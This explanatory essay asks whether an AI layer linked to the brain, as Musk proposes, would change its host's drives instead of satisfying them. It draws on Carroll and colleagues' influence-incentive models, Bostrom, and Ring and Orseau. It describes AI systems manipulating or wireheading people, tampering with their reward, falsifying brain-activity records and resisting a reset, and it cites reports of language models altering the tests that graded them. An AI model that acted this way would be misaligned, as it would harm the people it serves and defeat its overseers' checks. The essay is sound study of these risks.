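# Would an AI layer built to serve a person's drives change those drives instead?

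## What is an AI layer on the brain, and why expect it to serve the drives beneath it?

An AI layer is a proposed artificial intelligence system that would connect so closely to a person's brain that it worked as another level of their thinking. Nobody has built one. The idea comes from work on brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals between neurons and a machine. Its best-known advocate is Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016. Existing implants have much narrower uses. Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive Neuralink's device, uses it to move a cursor by thought, as Vance reports in *The Merge*.

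Musk argues for the layer partly on grounds of safety. He expects machines to outthink people in every way, and he would rather people join them than compete with them. The obvious fear is that a far more intelligent partner would push the human aside. Musk replies by comparing the machine to the cortex, which in this debate means the outer sheet of the brain that handles perception, reasoning and planning. He says the clever cortex already works for the simple limbic system, a group of brain structures involved in emotion, motivation and memory, so a still cleverer machine might work for both.

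A system can end a person's hunger by feeding them or by turning the hunger off, so a layer built to satisfy drives might change them instead. Musk's comparison does not obviously rule this out.

### Musk's argument

At a technology conference in 2016, Musk proposed "an AI layer" above the cortex that would work with a person as symbiotically as the cortex works with the limbic system, according to Digital Trends' *Elon Musk thinks we should insert 'neural laces' into our brains* (2016). A year later he suggested that a fast link to the brain "maybe solves the control problem", the problem of keeping a machine more capable than its makers under their control, according to Space.com's *Cyborg Future*. He has also argued that the layer partly exists, describing phones, computers and watches in Axios' *Elon Musk* as a digital layer on people's thinking. He wants to go further partly because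 he does not want governments and large corporations to monopolize machine intelligence.

He gave a fuller statement in 2019, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Elon Musk* episode, number 49 of a long-running interview series. There he called the human brain a "monkey brain with a computer stuck on it" and held that the monkey does the steering. The limbic system is hungry, tired, angry or lustful. It has no idea what the cortex is up to; it passes on the impulse, and the cortex works out how to satisfy it. His main example was sex. People have put a stupendous amount of thought into having sex without procreation, which he found a rather silly use of an advanced computer, except that it makes the limbic system happy. He added that he had never met anyone who wanted to be rid of either part. Set out in steps, the reasoning runs:

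1. The limbic system supplies a person's basic impulses.
2. The cortex is far more intelligent than the limbic system, which does not understand what the cortex does.
3. The cortex nonetheless spends much of its effort on satisfying limbic impulses.
4. The two work well together, and people are glad to have both.
5. So a huge gap in intelligence does not by itself stop the more intelligent part of a mind from serving the less intelligent part.
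6. A digital superintelligence, meaning a machine far beyond human ability, could join the brain as a third layer and stand to the cortex roughly as the cortex stands to the limbic system.
7. So the superintelligence might coexist peacefully with both.

Musk did not number his steps, and he only implied step 5 and the second half of step 6. The argument depends mostly on these, because they extend it from the cortex to a superintelligence. Step 5 claims only that intelligence does not always take charge, and the single case of the cortex is enough to show that. Predicting that a very different system would also serve the drives beneath it requires some idea of why the cortex does, and whether the same cause would operate in the machine.

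Musk offered no such account, and some likely causes would not apply to an AI layer. The cortex and the limbic system grow in the same embryo from the same genes, share a bloodstream and die together. Natural selection worked against brains whose parts conflicted too much. An AI layer would have whatever aims a company's training process happened to produce, and it need not die when its user does. Step 3 is also open to doubt, since people suppress, train and redirect their impulses as well.

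Musk claimed only that there is "room for optimism", so showing that his argument guarantees nothing does not refute it. When Fridman asked whether Neuralink might let people merge with improving AI systems, Musk put the chance at "above zero percent" and went along with a joke about one-in-a-million odds. The argument still deserves a close look because symbiosis with AI is Neuralink's declared long-term aim.

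In 2019 Musk had spoken only of coexistence, which doesn't require either party to work for the other. By 2024 he had gone further. Asked what use a superintelligent species would have for humans, he said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk* (episode 438) that they might be a "source of will". He described wants as starting in the limbic system and passing through the cortex to the computing layer, and gave dating apps as an example of gigawatts of computing already serving an old limbic drive. In a benign future, he suggested, the AI might be "simply trying to make the human limbic system happy". This goal is loosely defined, because happiness in this sense is a state of the brain, and a machine wired into the brain could produce it in more than one way.

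Fridman also objected that human will is more than limbic, since people want power and some want to relieve suffering. Musk thought the wish for power was limbic too, but he granted that some goals are "fairly cerebral", including his own goal of understanding the universe. Later in the conversation, he recommended that engineers delete more parts from a design than feels comfortable, and he called this a cortical override of a limbic instinct. So by his account, some wants do not start in the limbic system, and the cortex can sometimes override those that do. A layer that served only the limbic system would therefore serve only part of a person, and perhaps the part that the person was trying to override.

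In 2024, Musk saw a danger in how slowly people communicate with computers. He argued that people put out so little information per second that a computer dealing with a person is like a person dealing with a tree. You might very much like to make the tree happy, but you get almost no information from it. He thought a faster link would help align machines with what people collectively want, though he would not call it a panacea or a sure thing. It is reasonable to think that a layer that receives more from its user can learn more about what the user wants. But that knowledge doesn't ensure that the layer will serve what the user wants, and a link that runs in both directions also gives it a quicker way to change what the user wants.

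On 21 August 2025 (according to Telecom Live's *Elon Musk's bizarre prediction for future*), Musk posted on X that "AI is obviously gonna one-shot the human limbic system". In video games, to one-shot an opponent is to defeat it with a single blow. He also predicted that AI would nevertheless raise the birth rate, and added that "we're gonna program it that way". Futurism, which quotes the post, thought the two claims contradictory, since people who fall for chatbots seem unlikely to have more children.

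The post is also hard to reconcile with the layer argument, in which the limbic system sets the direction and the machine follows. In the post, the machine overwhelms the limbic system, and programmers decide where people's desires, or at least their behaviour, will go next. Many people might welcome more births, but someone other than the parents would have chosen that goal. The post is weak evidence, because it is short and unexplained, and it is about AI in general and does not mention implants. Still, the most prominent advocate of the layer evidently regards the limbic system as something that AI can act on.

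### The brain did not grow in layers

Musk's picture of the brain is an old one. The anatomist Paul Broca applied the word "limbic", from the Latin for border, to the curved rim of the cortex in 1878, and the neuroscientist Paul MacLean coined "limbic system" in 1952 (Rajmohan and Mohandas, 2007, *The limbic system*). MacLean later proposed the triune brain, in which a reptilian core handles instinct and routine, a limbic system that came with the early mammals handles emotion, and a neocortex that came last handles thought. *The Brain Is Adaptive Not Triune* quotes his comparison of the three to "interconnected biological computers", then dismisses the model as outdated. Wait But Why's popular essay on Neuralink, *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*, retells the story as a series of bosses who join the brain one after another.

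This is wrong as an account of evolution. Neurobiologists long ago abandoned the idea that newer brain structures were added on top of older ones, though psychology textbooks still repeat it, according to Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen's *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020). *Art therapy and neuroscience* explains that reptiles and mammals have corresponding structures that differ in size and proportion, whereas MacLean's model implies that reptiles have no limbic or neocortical regions.

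The names "limbic system" and "cortex" don't divide the brain cleanly into a part that wants and a part that thinks, either. *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains* points out that researchers have never settled what the limbic system does as a whole, or even which parts belong to it, and that the usual lists include pieces of cortex such as the hippocampus and the olfactory cortex. Limbic structures also take part in many other systems. According to *Evidence for evolutionary specialization in human limbic structures*, emotion contributes to social decisions and to working out what other people think, which are among the most "cortical" activities.

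The term "limbic system" does describe a real group of brain regions, though. Nabil Imam's team compared brains across 182 species and found that when one limbic region is larger, the others tend to be larger too, while the neocortex is smaller. Georgia Tech's *The Myth of the 'Lizard Brain'* contrasts the nine-banded armadillo, which lives by smell and has a massive limbic system, with the squirrel monkey, which lives by sight and whose brain is mostly neocortex. The team attributes the pattern to two kinds of wiring that compete for limited space. Neocortical circuits form spatial maps, in which neighbouring points on the skin have neighbouring places in the brain. Limbic circuits use scattered patterns, more like a bar code, which suit smells and memories. On this account, the limbic regions form a group because they share a style of wiring, whereas Musk's argument is about a function,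 supplying desires.

"Limbic" and "cortex" are therefore best read as shorthand for two functions: producing basic wants, and working out how to meet them. Most of Musk's reasoning still holds on this reading, since it doesn't depend on which function is older. However, calling AI a third layer wrongly suggests that an earlier layer was once added to a finished brain and worked with it without conflict. The parts of the brain evolved together, each adjusting to the others over hundreds of millions of years, so an AI layer would be the first one added to a finished brain.

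### Satisfying a drive and changing it

Suppose a man moves to a new city where he knows nobody, gets lonely in the evenings, and tells his AI layer that he wants company. It could find him a climbing club, remind him of a former colleague who lives nearby and help him through an awkward first dinner. It could also stimulate his brain so that, alone on the sofa, he feels as he would after a good evening with friends. Or it could weaken his need for other people over a few weeks, until being alone no longer bothers him. In all three cases he would truthfully report that he was no longer lonely, but he would have made friends only in the first.

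The man is the *host*, the person whose brain carries the AI layer and whom its makers mean it to serve. His need for company is a *drive*, a basic motivating state like hunger, fear or lust. A *preference* is a ranking of outcomes. He may prefer dinner with one friend to a loud party, and that ranking depends partly on his drives, but also on his beliefs about parties and on what he has thought through. His *stated preference* is what he says he wants now. His *idealised preference* is what he would want with more knowledge, clearer thinking and more time to reflect. The two can differ. Tonight he asks for company, but after a month's thought he might conclude that he should never have taken the job.

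*Reshaping* means changing the strength or object of a drive or preference, whether the change is good or bad. A smoker who wants to lose the craving would welcome such reshaping, and good advice from a friend often reshapes preferences. *Manipulation* is reshaping that bypasses or exploits the host's judgement. Philosophers dispute exactly what counts as manipulation, and the dispute matters a great deal when the suspected manipulator is part of the host's own mind.

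How a layer could do any of this depends on its connection to the brain. An implant that only *reads* records the activity of neurons, which is all Arbaugh's cursor needs. A device with *write access* can alter brain activity directly. Musk wants Neuralink's implant to do both. In 2024 he described it as a general input-output device and predicted that future hardware could produce more or less any experience by triggering the right neurons, reasoning that smells and emotions are electrical signals.

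In 2019 he had said that the machine would have to do nearly all the adjusting because the brain is not very plastic. He was talking about how neurons and electrodes come to exchange signals, and he allowed that a brain would adapt somewhat to a device that stimulates it. His remark doesn't show that a host's motives would stay the same. A layer could also change them without write access to the brain. It could use well-timed words to talk the lonely man out of wanting friends, as a persuasive person might.

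The term *wireheading* comes from science fiction about people who run a current into the pleasure centres of their own brains. In writing on AI it usually means that an agent tampers with its own reward. For example, a cleaning robot that earns points whenever its camera detects no dirt might cover the camera. The term can also mean that a servant stimulates the one it serves. *Wireheading the host* means producing the signal or feeling of a satisfied drive without bringing about what the drive is for, as when the layer gives the man on the sofa the glow of friendship. Weakening his need for company is different, because it doesn't give him a false feeling of having been with friends. If engineers reward the layer according to a signal of contentment that it reads from the host's brain, the layer can do both kinds of wireheading at once, tampering with its own reward by stimulating the host.

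## Why could changing a drive cost less than satisfying it?

The engineers who build the lonely man's layer need to measure how well it serves him. One obvious measure is the gap between the company he wants and the company he has, with a smaller gap scoring higher. The layer can close that gap by finding him friends or by weakening his need for company. The score is the same either way, so a layer that maximises it will favour whichever takes less effort.

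In an invented example, the layer earns 10 points for each day on which the man feels no lack of company. If it meets his need, it loses 5 points a day because it has to find people, arrange evenings and persuade him to go out, so it nets 5. If it damps the need instead, it loses 30 points once. After that, an occasional phone call keeps him content, so the layer loses only 1 point a day and nets 9.

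| Running total after | Meeting the need | Damping the need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5 | −21 |
| 7 days | 35 | 33 |
| 8 days | 40 | 42 |
| 30 days | 150 | 240 |
| 1 year | 1,825 | 3,255 |

Damping has the higher total score from day 8 onward. In general, it scores higher once the number of days exceeds the one-off penalty divided by the points saved each day, which here is 30 divided by 4, or 7.5 days. The 10 points for a contented day don't affect this comparison because both options earn them. Even if the engineers made the man's contentment worth 100 points a day, damping would still score higher from day 8, so giving his contentment more weight would not protect his need for company.

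The example assumes that a faint need, fully met, scores as high as a strong need, fully met. That is true if the layer is scored on the gap, since both gaps are zero, but it may not be true if the layer is scored on how much he enjoys his evenings. If the man earned the layer only 6 points a day after damping, the layer would net 5 a day, the same as from meeting the need, and would never recover the 30. But scoring a layer on enjoyment gives it a different incentive, to strengthen whichever wants are easy to satisfy.

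In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a broader version of the problem called perverse instantiation, in which an AI does what people asked in a way they did not foresee and would not want. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives the example of an AI that is asked to make people smile and does it by manipulating their facial muscles or brain chemistry. Forbidding one method may only lead the AI to another. In IEET's retelling of Bostrom's sequence, programmers rule out interference with the muscles, so the AI stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. When the goal is to make people happy, the AI puts electrodes in their pleasure centres, which is wireheading the host.

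Bostrom's examples mostly concern faking the result, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell worried about changes to the wants themselves. *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a summary of part of his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, includes the question of how anyone could know that a machine built to satisfy preferences would not change them into ones that are easier to satisfy. Russell's example was YouTube's recommender, which had reportedly nudged users towards extreme political views because such users were easier to keep, according to 80,000 Hours' notes on an interview with him. He later helped to express this worry mathematically.

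### The formal version

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, started from the Markov decision process, or MDP, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. At each step the agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent collects a reward. A single fixed rule, the reward function, sets the size of the reward. Their Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, lets the rule change as the person changes. It has five parts, written ⟨S, Θ, A, T, Rθ⟩:

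- S is the set of states the world can be in. In one the man is alone, and in another he is among friends.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A single cognitive state, θ, covers anything in him that affects how he judges events, including his preferences, beliefs and emotions, and so also his drives.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T is the transition function. Given the present state, the present θ and the AI's action, it gives the probability of each possible next state and next θ.
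- Rθ is a family of reward functions, one for each θ, so the same event can earn one reward from the man as he is and another from the man as he might become.

Because T covers θ as well as the state of the world, an action can change the person who judges it. The model does not settle which θ should do the judging. The engineers have to decide that, and one option is real-time reward, which judges each step by the person as he is at that step:

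U = Σ Rθₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed over t = 0, 1, …, H − 1

Here sₜ, aₜ and θₜ are the state, the action and the cognitive state at step t, and H, the horizon, is the number of steps that count. The rule is attractive because it seems to require only that the person be satisfied at every moment. A recommender system trained by trial and error to collect clicks maximises roughly the same quantity, since each click comes from a user whose tastes may already have shifted. The daily score in the company example works the same way.

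To tell whether an AI influenced someone, we need to know how he would have changed anyway. Carroll and colleagues use a policy of inaction as the baseline, where a policy is a rule that picks an action for each situation. A policy influences the person if it gives his future cognitive states different probabilities than inaction would. An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that maximises it influences him. The definition includes side effects, so the AI need not intend to change him.

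Inaction is an awkward baseline for an AI layer. If someone has thought with its help for ten years, switching it off might change their wants more than leaving it on. The group admits that the baseline is hard to determine in practice and defends it mainly as an aid to theory.

Satisfying a drive can be hard to tell apart from changing it, because satisfying a drive usually weakens it for a while. Someone who has just eaten breakfast does not want another. Carroll and colleagues doubt that this should count as a change in the person's reward function, but they point out that current methods of learning rewards from human feedback don't distinguish satiety from a change in preference. If a system measured only hunger, breakfast and an appetite suppressant could look much the same.

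### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the group's main example, an AI can either expose Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing at each step. At first, Bob rates exposure at −100 and inaction at 10. One exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at +100 and inaction at −100. If the AI stops exposing him, he goes back to his old self.

Over one step, inaction earns 10 and exposing Bob earns −100. Over two steps, inaction earns 20, while exposing him both times earns −100 and then +100, a total of zero. Over three steps, inaction earns 30 and exposure earns 100. Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist therefore earns more real-time reward than inaction over any horizon longer than two steps, and each further step adds 90 to the advantage.

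Bob's objection counts only at the first step. After that, the scores come from Bob as the exposure has changed him. *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?*, a discussion of Russell's book, reports Russell asking whether it would ever make sense for someone who prefers A to B to choose to start preferring B. Bob would refuse if asked at the outset, but the later scores outweigh his objection in the total because there are more of them.

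The same numbers can describe a more appealing case. Diana is scrolling on the couch, too tired to want nudges from her AI personal trainer. If it nudges her anyway, she works out, feels energised and then wants to be nudged even when she is tired. Many people would side with the trainer. Carroll and colleagues gave Diana and Bob mathematically identical problems to show that we may not be able to tell from a case's structure whether a change is welcome. We can infer from an influence incentive that the best policies will change a person, but not whether they will harm him.

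### When a long horizon guarantees influence

Bob's numbers were chosen for illustration, but Theorem 1 in the same paper covers a whole class of simple cases. It assumes a finite model with two cognitive states, original and altered, in which each action's outcome is certain. The person starts in the original state. Only one particular action in one situation can alter him, the AI can reach that situation, and the change is permanent.

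Over a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises real-time reward will alter the person if the long-run average reward per step that the AI can earn after altering him is higher, by some fixed margin, than the most it can earn without ever altering him. The altered person judges the reward in the first case, and the original person judges it in the second.

In the proof, reaching the right situation and changing the drive take a fixed number of steps. The loss from those steps, averaged over the whole period, shrinks towards zero as the horizon grows, while the gain continues at every step. In the company example, the averages are 5 and 9, so the theorem applies if the damping is permanent. It would still apply if damping meant losing 30,000 points instead of 30, although the layer would then need more than 20 years to come out ahead.

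The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so influence can also be worthwhile where its assumptions fail. Bob's case is an example, since he reverts whenever the AI does nothing. The theorem gives no fixed number of steps that counts as long enough, and it does not cover drives that drift or recover by chance, as human drives presumably do. It also describes the best policy, which a real system might never find.

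### Should the altered person's scores count?

A defender of real-time reward could accept this arithmetic and still argue that nothing has gone wrong. If the man is just as content with a weaker need for company, and keeping him content takes fewer resources, perhaps the layer should weaken that need. The defender could cite Bob the conspiracy theorist, who is pleased with his videos.

Carroll and colleagues reply that this defence needs two assumptions that scholars dispute. The first is that a person's good can be added up moment by moment. The second is that a point awarded by one of the person's selves is worth the same as a point awarded by another. They accept the first for the sake of their analysis but remain agnostic about the second.

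The defender might add that Bob's −100 was not large enough, and that if he truly dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should have named a figure that outweighed all the later steps. But if the original Bob may raise his figure to get his way, the altered Bob may do the same, and the two could keep raising their figures indefinitely.

Another of the group's examples is harder to defend. In his original state, a person gives inaction a score of 5 and influence a score of 0. In the altered state, he gives inaction 25 and influence 20. In both states he would rather the AI did nothing. Yet over ten steps, inaction totals 50, while influencing him for nine steps and stopping at the tenth totals 185 (0, then eight scores of 20, then 25). Influence gets the higher total because the altered person scores both options higher. A layer that could lift its host's mood directly might face similar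 scores. The host would rate each day more highly after the change, but both before and after it he would want the layer to leave his mood alone.

This seems a good reason to reject real-time reward as a definition of what is good for the host. It doesn't show that every change in a drive is bad, and Diana's altered self may well have the better judgement. But we can't tell her case from Bob's by the total.

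### What the mechanism needs

In the example of the man who wants company, damping his drive works better than satisfying it only if four conditions all hold. The layer must be able to affect the drive, the altered drive must be the one used to score the results, the change must take little effort compared with what it saves, and the time horizon must be long enough for the savings to make up for that effort. If any of these fails, the layer does better by finding the man some friends.

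A layer that cannot alter a drive has no influence incentive over it, whatever the layer's objective, but drives that nothing can alter are probably rare. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a workshop paper that treats preferences as states an AI can change, collects evidence that hunger changes what people want and how patiently they wait for it, and that a question's wording can change their answer. After a choice, people often come to value the chosen option more, especially if their preference was weak to begin with. So even asking the host what he wants might change it slightly.

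An AI could also change what someone wants by getting in their way. In a thought experiment by Carroll and colleagues, a robot and a person play the cooking game Overcooked together. Both earn points for finished soups, but the person also enjoys either carrying onions or delivering plates, and comes to prefer whichever job they do. Each soup needs three onions and only one plate, so someone who prefers carrying onions has more to enjoy. If the person starts out preferring plates, a robot that maximises real-time reward has an incentive to block the plates until the person gives in, carries onions and learns to like it.

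Changing the drive scores better than satisfying it only if the system also scores outcomes by the altered drive. If the engineers kept Bob's original judgement as the permanent standard, every exposure would score −100 however much he came to enjoy it, and doing nothing would score higher over any time horizon. A fixed standard has drawbacks too, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

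The condition can also fail because people have different kinds of wants. Kanwal and Tran distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values, whereas the DR-MDP combines them into a single θ. A man whose need for company has faded may still believe that friendship matters and that his life is going badly without it. If the layer's score were based on that belief, reducing his need for company would not be enough. The layer would also have to change what he values, which would probably be harder than raising a score based on a momentary feeling.

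Economists often use people's choices or their willingness to pay to measure how well off they are. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) points out that this measure becomes unreliable once the system that serves people's preferences also helps to produce them. The paper also describes an AI delegate that pursues a person's stated objective while gradually narrowing their ability to revise it. Such a delegate might leave the person's drives unchanged, so comparing those drives before and after would not reveal the damage.

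Whether damping a need saves anything depends on how many points a day it takes to keep the need damped and how many it takes to meet it. If the damped need required 5 points of upkeep a day instead of 1, damping would save nothing. It would also save nothing if the man's old friends moved in next door and meeting his need for company took only 1 point a day. The drives most at risk are therefore those that take a lot of effort to satisfy and little to alter, which would include the need for other people if technology makes it easy to soothe.

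*Polarization by Design* (2025) models what happens in politics when changing people's preferences gets cheaper. An elite needs a majority for its policy and can pay to shift public opinion. As AI makes persuasion cheaper, the elite can increasingly choose public preferences instead of treating them as a fixed constraint. The elite isn't trying to satisfy anyone, so the parallel with the layer is limited to cost. But the elite also has a motive that the company example lacks. It does not know which policies it will favour later, and it pushes society towards polarisation because a divided public is cheaper to steer when the elite's aims change. A layer with uncertain future instructions might likewise benefit from a host whose wants were easy to change, though nobody has shown this.

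Even when a drive is easy to change, the benefit must last. In one example from Carroll and colleagues, the AI has to stick with its first choice. Inaction earns 1 point a step. Influence loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, with the reward falling by 1 each step after that and eventually turning negative. Influence is the better choice for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. Shorter horizons don't leave enough time to make up for the early losses, and over longer ones the declining rewards use up the gain. An artificial pleasure that faded with repetition might follow this pattern.

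The remaining factor is the horizon, the length of time over which engineers score the layer. Over a single week, the layer would score higher by finding the man friends, with 35 points against 33. But a short horizon doesn't prevent influence that raises the score immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets clicks now but loses users' trust later, so a recommender optimized only for the next step will serve it, while one optimized over a longer period may not. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. Yet a longer horizon can also reward slower kinds of influence, such as building an addictive habit.

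A system's effective horizon can also be longer than it looks. A recommender that picks one video at a time may rank videos by how long it expects the whole session to last, and its makers may keep retraining it on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that such repeated retraining moves the system towards the policy a long-range planner would choose, if its predictions become accurate enough. In practice, changing conditions and poor predictions may weaken the effect. A layer that chose only one day's action at a time, based on the host's predicted contentment over the coming year, could still learn to spend the first week reducing his need for company.

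## Would a capable layer take the cheaper route?

The layer in the company example had the goal of earning points, so it took the easier way of earning them. A real layer might have a different goal, such as for the man to have friends. Damping his need for friends would not achieve that, however easy it was. To predict which route a layer would take, we need to know its goal as well as how much effort each route takes.

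Hunger is a simpler case than loneliness, because nearly everyone agrees on what hunger is for.

### Three goals a layer might have

Suppose engineers build a layer to look after its host's hunger. Depending on how they train it, it could end up with any of three goals:

- With a *signal goal*, the layer tries to keep down the brain activity that accompanies hunger.
- With a *feeling goal*, it tries to make the host feel well fed.
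- With an *outcome goal*, it tries to bring about what hunger is for, which is enough food for his body.

One evening the host is working late and hasn't eaten since breakfast. The layer could order him a meal, silence the hunger signal so that he stops thinking about food, or make him feel full without eating.

| | Silencing the signal | Inducing fullness | Ordering a meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal goal | Works | Works if fullness quiets the signal | Works |
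| Feeling goal | Works partly: no hunger, but no satisfaction either | Works | Works |
| Outcome goal | Fails | Fails | Works |

Ordering a meal works for every goal, so a host whose layer ordered dinner every night could not tell which goal the layer had. He might find out only when food became hard to get, or when the layer gained write access to his brain.

An outcome goal rules out both shortcuts but allows others. The layer could arrange for a feeding tube, or it could boost the host's appetite so that he ate without reminders, which would also be reshaping.

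For some drives, it is hard to say what the outcome should be. Lust presumably evolved because it led to children, but Musk's example was people who have sex and avoid having children, and few of them think they are cheating themselves. A layer with an outcome goal for lust would need to follow the host's idea of what lust is for, since he may not want children at all.

### Does removing a desire satisfy it?

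If silencing hunger gave the host what he wanted, a signal goal would be enough. Bertrand Russell's theory of desire comes close to implying this. As Baumann explains in *Ludwig’s Punch and Bertie’s Comeback*, Russell thought that discomfort sets off a certain kind of behaviour, and that we desire whatever ends that behaviour. Ludwig Wittgenstein objected that if he wanted an apple and someone took away his appetite by punching him in the stomach, Russell's theory would imply that he had wanted the punch.

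Russell held that a desire is for whatever ends it. Wittgenstein objected that, on this theory, a man who wanted an apple but lost his appetite when someone punched him in the stomach would have wanted the punch. For Wittgenstein, a desire is connected to its object by its meaning, so wanting an apple already settles what would satisfy the want. Griffin, in *Russell's Neutral Monist Theory of Desire*, calls the objection "seemingly overwhelming" and adds that Russell had once used essentially the same argument against William James's theory of knowledge. An engineer who rewards a layer for a quiet hunger signal has in effect adopted Russell's theory, and the layer may quiet the signal without feeding the person.

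Removing one desire can still satisfy another. The host who is working late may want both to eat and to stop being distracted. Removing his hunger would end the distraction, and he might even be grateful for it.

### Parfit's drug

A layer could also create a desire in order to fulfil it. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagined giving you an addictive drug. Every morning you would wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire would become very painful if you didn't meet it within an hour, but you would always have ample supplies. The injections would be neither pleasant nor painful, and the rest of your day would go on as before. Parfit assumed that you would not want this and would always regret it if he went ahead.

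Parfit was arguing against *summative* theories of what is good for a person, which add up the person's fulfilled desires, weighted by strength, and subtract the unfulfilled ones. Suppose each morning's craving has a strength of 10, and your standing wish not to be an addict has a strength of 3 a day. The drug then adds 7 a day, or 2,555 a year, so a summative theory implies that Parfit has made your life better. He found this implausible and preferred *global* theories, which count only desires about a part of your life as a whole, or about your whole life. You would rather not be an addict, both before and after the first injection, so on a global theory the drug makes your life worse.

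Real-time reward has the same weakness as the summative theories, so it could give a layer a reason to create cravings it could easily satisfy.

Parfit considered a simple repair, ignoring any desire that the person would prefer not to have, but this would imply that great pain cannot be bad for anyone. Someone in great pain strongly wants the pain to end, and would also prefer not to have that desire, so the repair would ignore it.

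Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, doubts that Parfit's drug case makes sense. You strongly want the injection, know you are getting it, and go on wanting it while it happens, so it is hard to see how you could feel no pleasure. If the injections are pleasant and harmless, Parfit is acting much like a friend who introduces you to a food that you come to crave every day and can always get. Your wish not to be an addict would then resemble the guilt of someone whose severe religious upbringing turned them against innocent pleasures.

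This is a good reply if the craving brings pleasure. A layer's makers might not check that it does, since the layer's score could depend only on how strong the craving is. Parfit could also stipulate that the supply would never run out, but a host would rely on a company to maintain it.

Heathwood describes another case, closer to the lonely man's. An eccentric billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeal to you, and you can never go back. A pill will gradually make you want all of them and stop you longing for your old life. Far more of your desires would be fulfilled than if you had stayed. Heathwood thinks the new life would be better for you, but he would turn it down himself and doesn't think refusing is irrational. So even someone who believes altered desires can make a life better may have reason to refuse to have theirs altered. It would take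 a further argument to show that a layer could make the change without asking.

### Nozick's machines

A feeling goal would be enough if nothing mattered to people except how their lives felt. Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, tested this idea by imagining a machine that could give you any experience you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes on your brain, believing you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things as well as experience doing them, to be a certain sort of person, and to have contact with something real.

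His argument relies on readers sharing his reaction. He knew some would say they would plug in, and in a 1989 version he asked them to notice whether their first impulse had been to refuse. He also allowed that using the machine temporarily might be useful, or give pleasures that were fine in limited doses. A host on a diet might similarly welcome an hour of artificial fullness.

Parfit's essay explains why philosophers disagree about a layer with a feeling goal. Suppose you strongly want other people not to deceive you, but they do and you never find out. Preference-hedonism, which counts only preferences about experiences you can detect, implies this is no worse for you than honesty. What Parfit calls the success theory, which counts all your preferences about your own life, implies it is worse. A layer with a feeling goal would serve the host well on the first theory but could fail him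 badly on the second.

Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which would produce in the world any result you would have produced. He found this disturbing too, because the machine would be living your life for you. This is a problem for outcome goals. Few people mind if somebody else cooks their dinner, but the lonely man may want to make friends himself. If a layer handled every conversation for him, he would never really have met the friends it made.

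### Why expect shortcuts?

The theoretical case for expecting shortcuts starts with a thought experiment about agents that can control what they observe. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, gave four idealised agents a *delusion box*, which lets an agent rewrite its observations before it receives them. The agents plan perfectly, which no real computer could do, and they differ only in what they maximise:

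- The reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward that arrives with its observations. It sets the box to show the highest possible reward at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent tries to reach a fixed goal quickly. It uses the box to show itself the observations that count as success.
- The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation. It uses the box to make its observations predictable.
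- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to learn as much as possible about its environment. It avoids constant use of the box, because the box would hide what it is trying to learn.

The reinforcement-learning agent will use the box even if it is not certain that the box exists, provided the probability is high enough. Let P be that probability, and let r be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that the agent expects if the box exists but it doesn't use it. Using the box yields an average of at least P per step. Leaving it alone yields at most P × r + (1 − P), which assumes the agent would get the full reward of 1 at every step if there were no box. So the agent will use the box if P is greater than 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, any probability above two-thirds is enough.

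The goal-seeking agent is the more worrying case for a layer's designers, because giving an agent a goal instead of a reward sounds like a solution. Ring and Orseau defined the goal in terms of the agent's observations, which the agent could fake. An outcome goal such as "the host has eaten" has the same weakness if the layer judges success only by its sensor readings, because the goal is then met whenever the sensors show that the host has eaten.

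Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can change an agent's code. In a simplified case, the reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because only a change to its code could reduce its perfect reward. A layer in that position might resist a host who tried to reset it.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues studied agents that can change the rule that scores them. *Reward tampering* means interfering with the process that produces the reward instead of doing the task. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its designers want diamonds in the goal area, but the initial rule mistakenly rewards rocks and penalises diamonds. The agent can visit a user, who corrects the rule, or step on tiles that switch the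 reward for each object between −1 and +1. A standard agent gets the most reward by setting both to +1 and then collecting rocks and diamonds alike.

A layer's scoring process would run partly through the host's brain. If the score depends on his hunger, changing his hunger is like stepping on the tiles. But a layer that pursued only a high score might find it even easier to falsify its own record of his brain activity. It would then leave his drives unchanged and let him go hungry.

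In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and independent evaluators reported that language models had sometimes altered the tests or scoring programs that graded their work, and that some had investigated how an evaluation would score them. Everitt and colleagues had written earlier that the agents of their time mostly lacked the ability to tamper seriously, but that is no longer a safe assumption. The reports give less evidence of why the models did this. A model might edit a test because it is pursuing a high score, or because similar edits happened to earn rewards in training and became a habit, but the user ends up with a broken program in both cases.

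### Why a capable system might refuse

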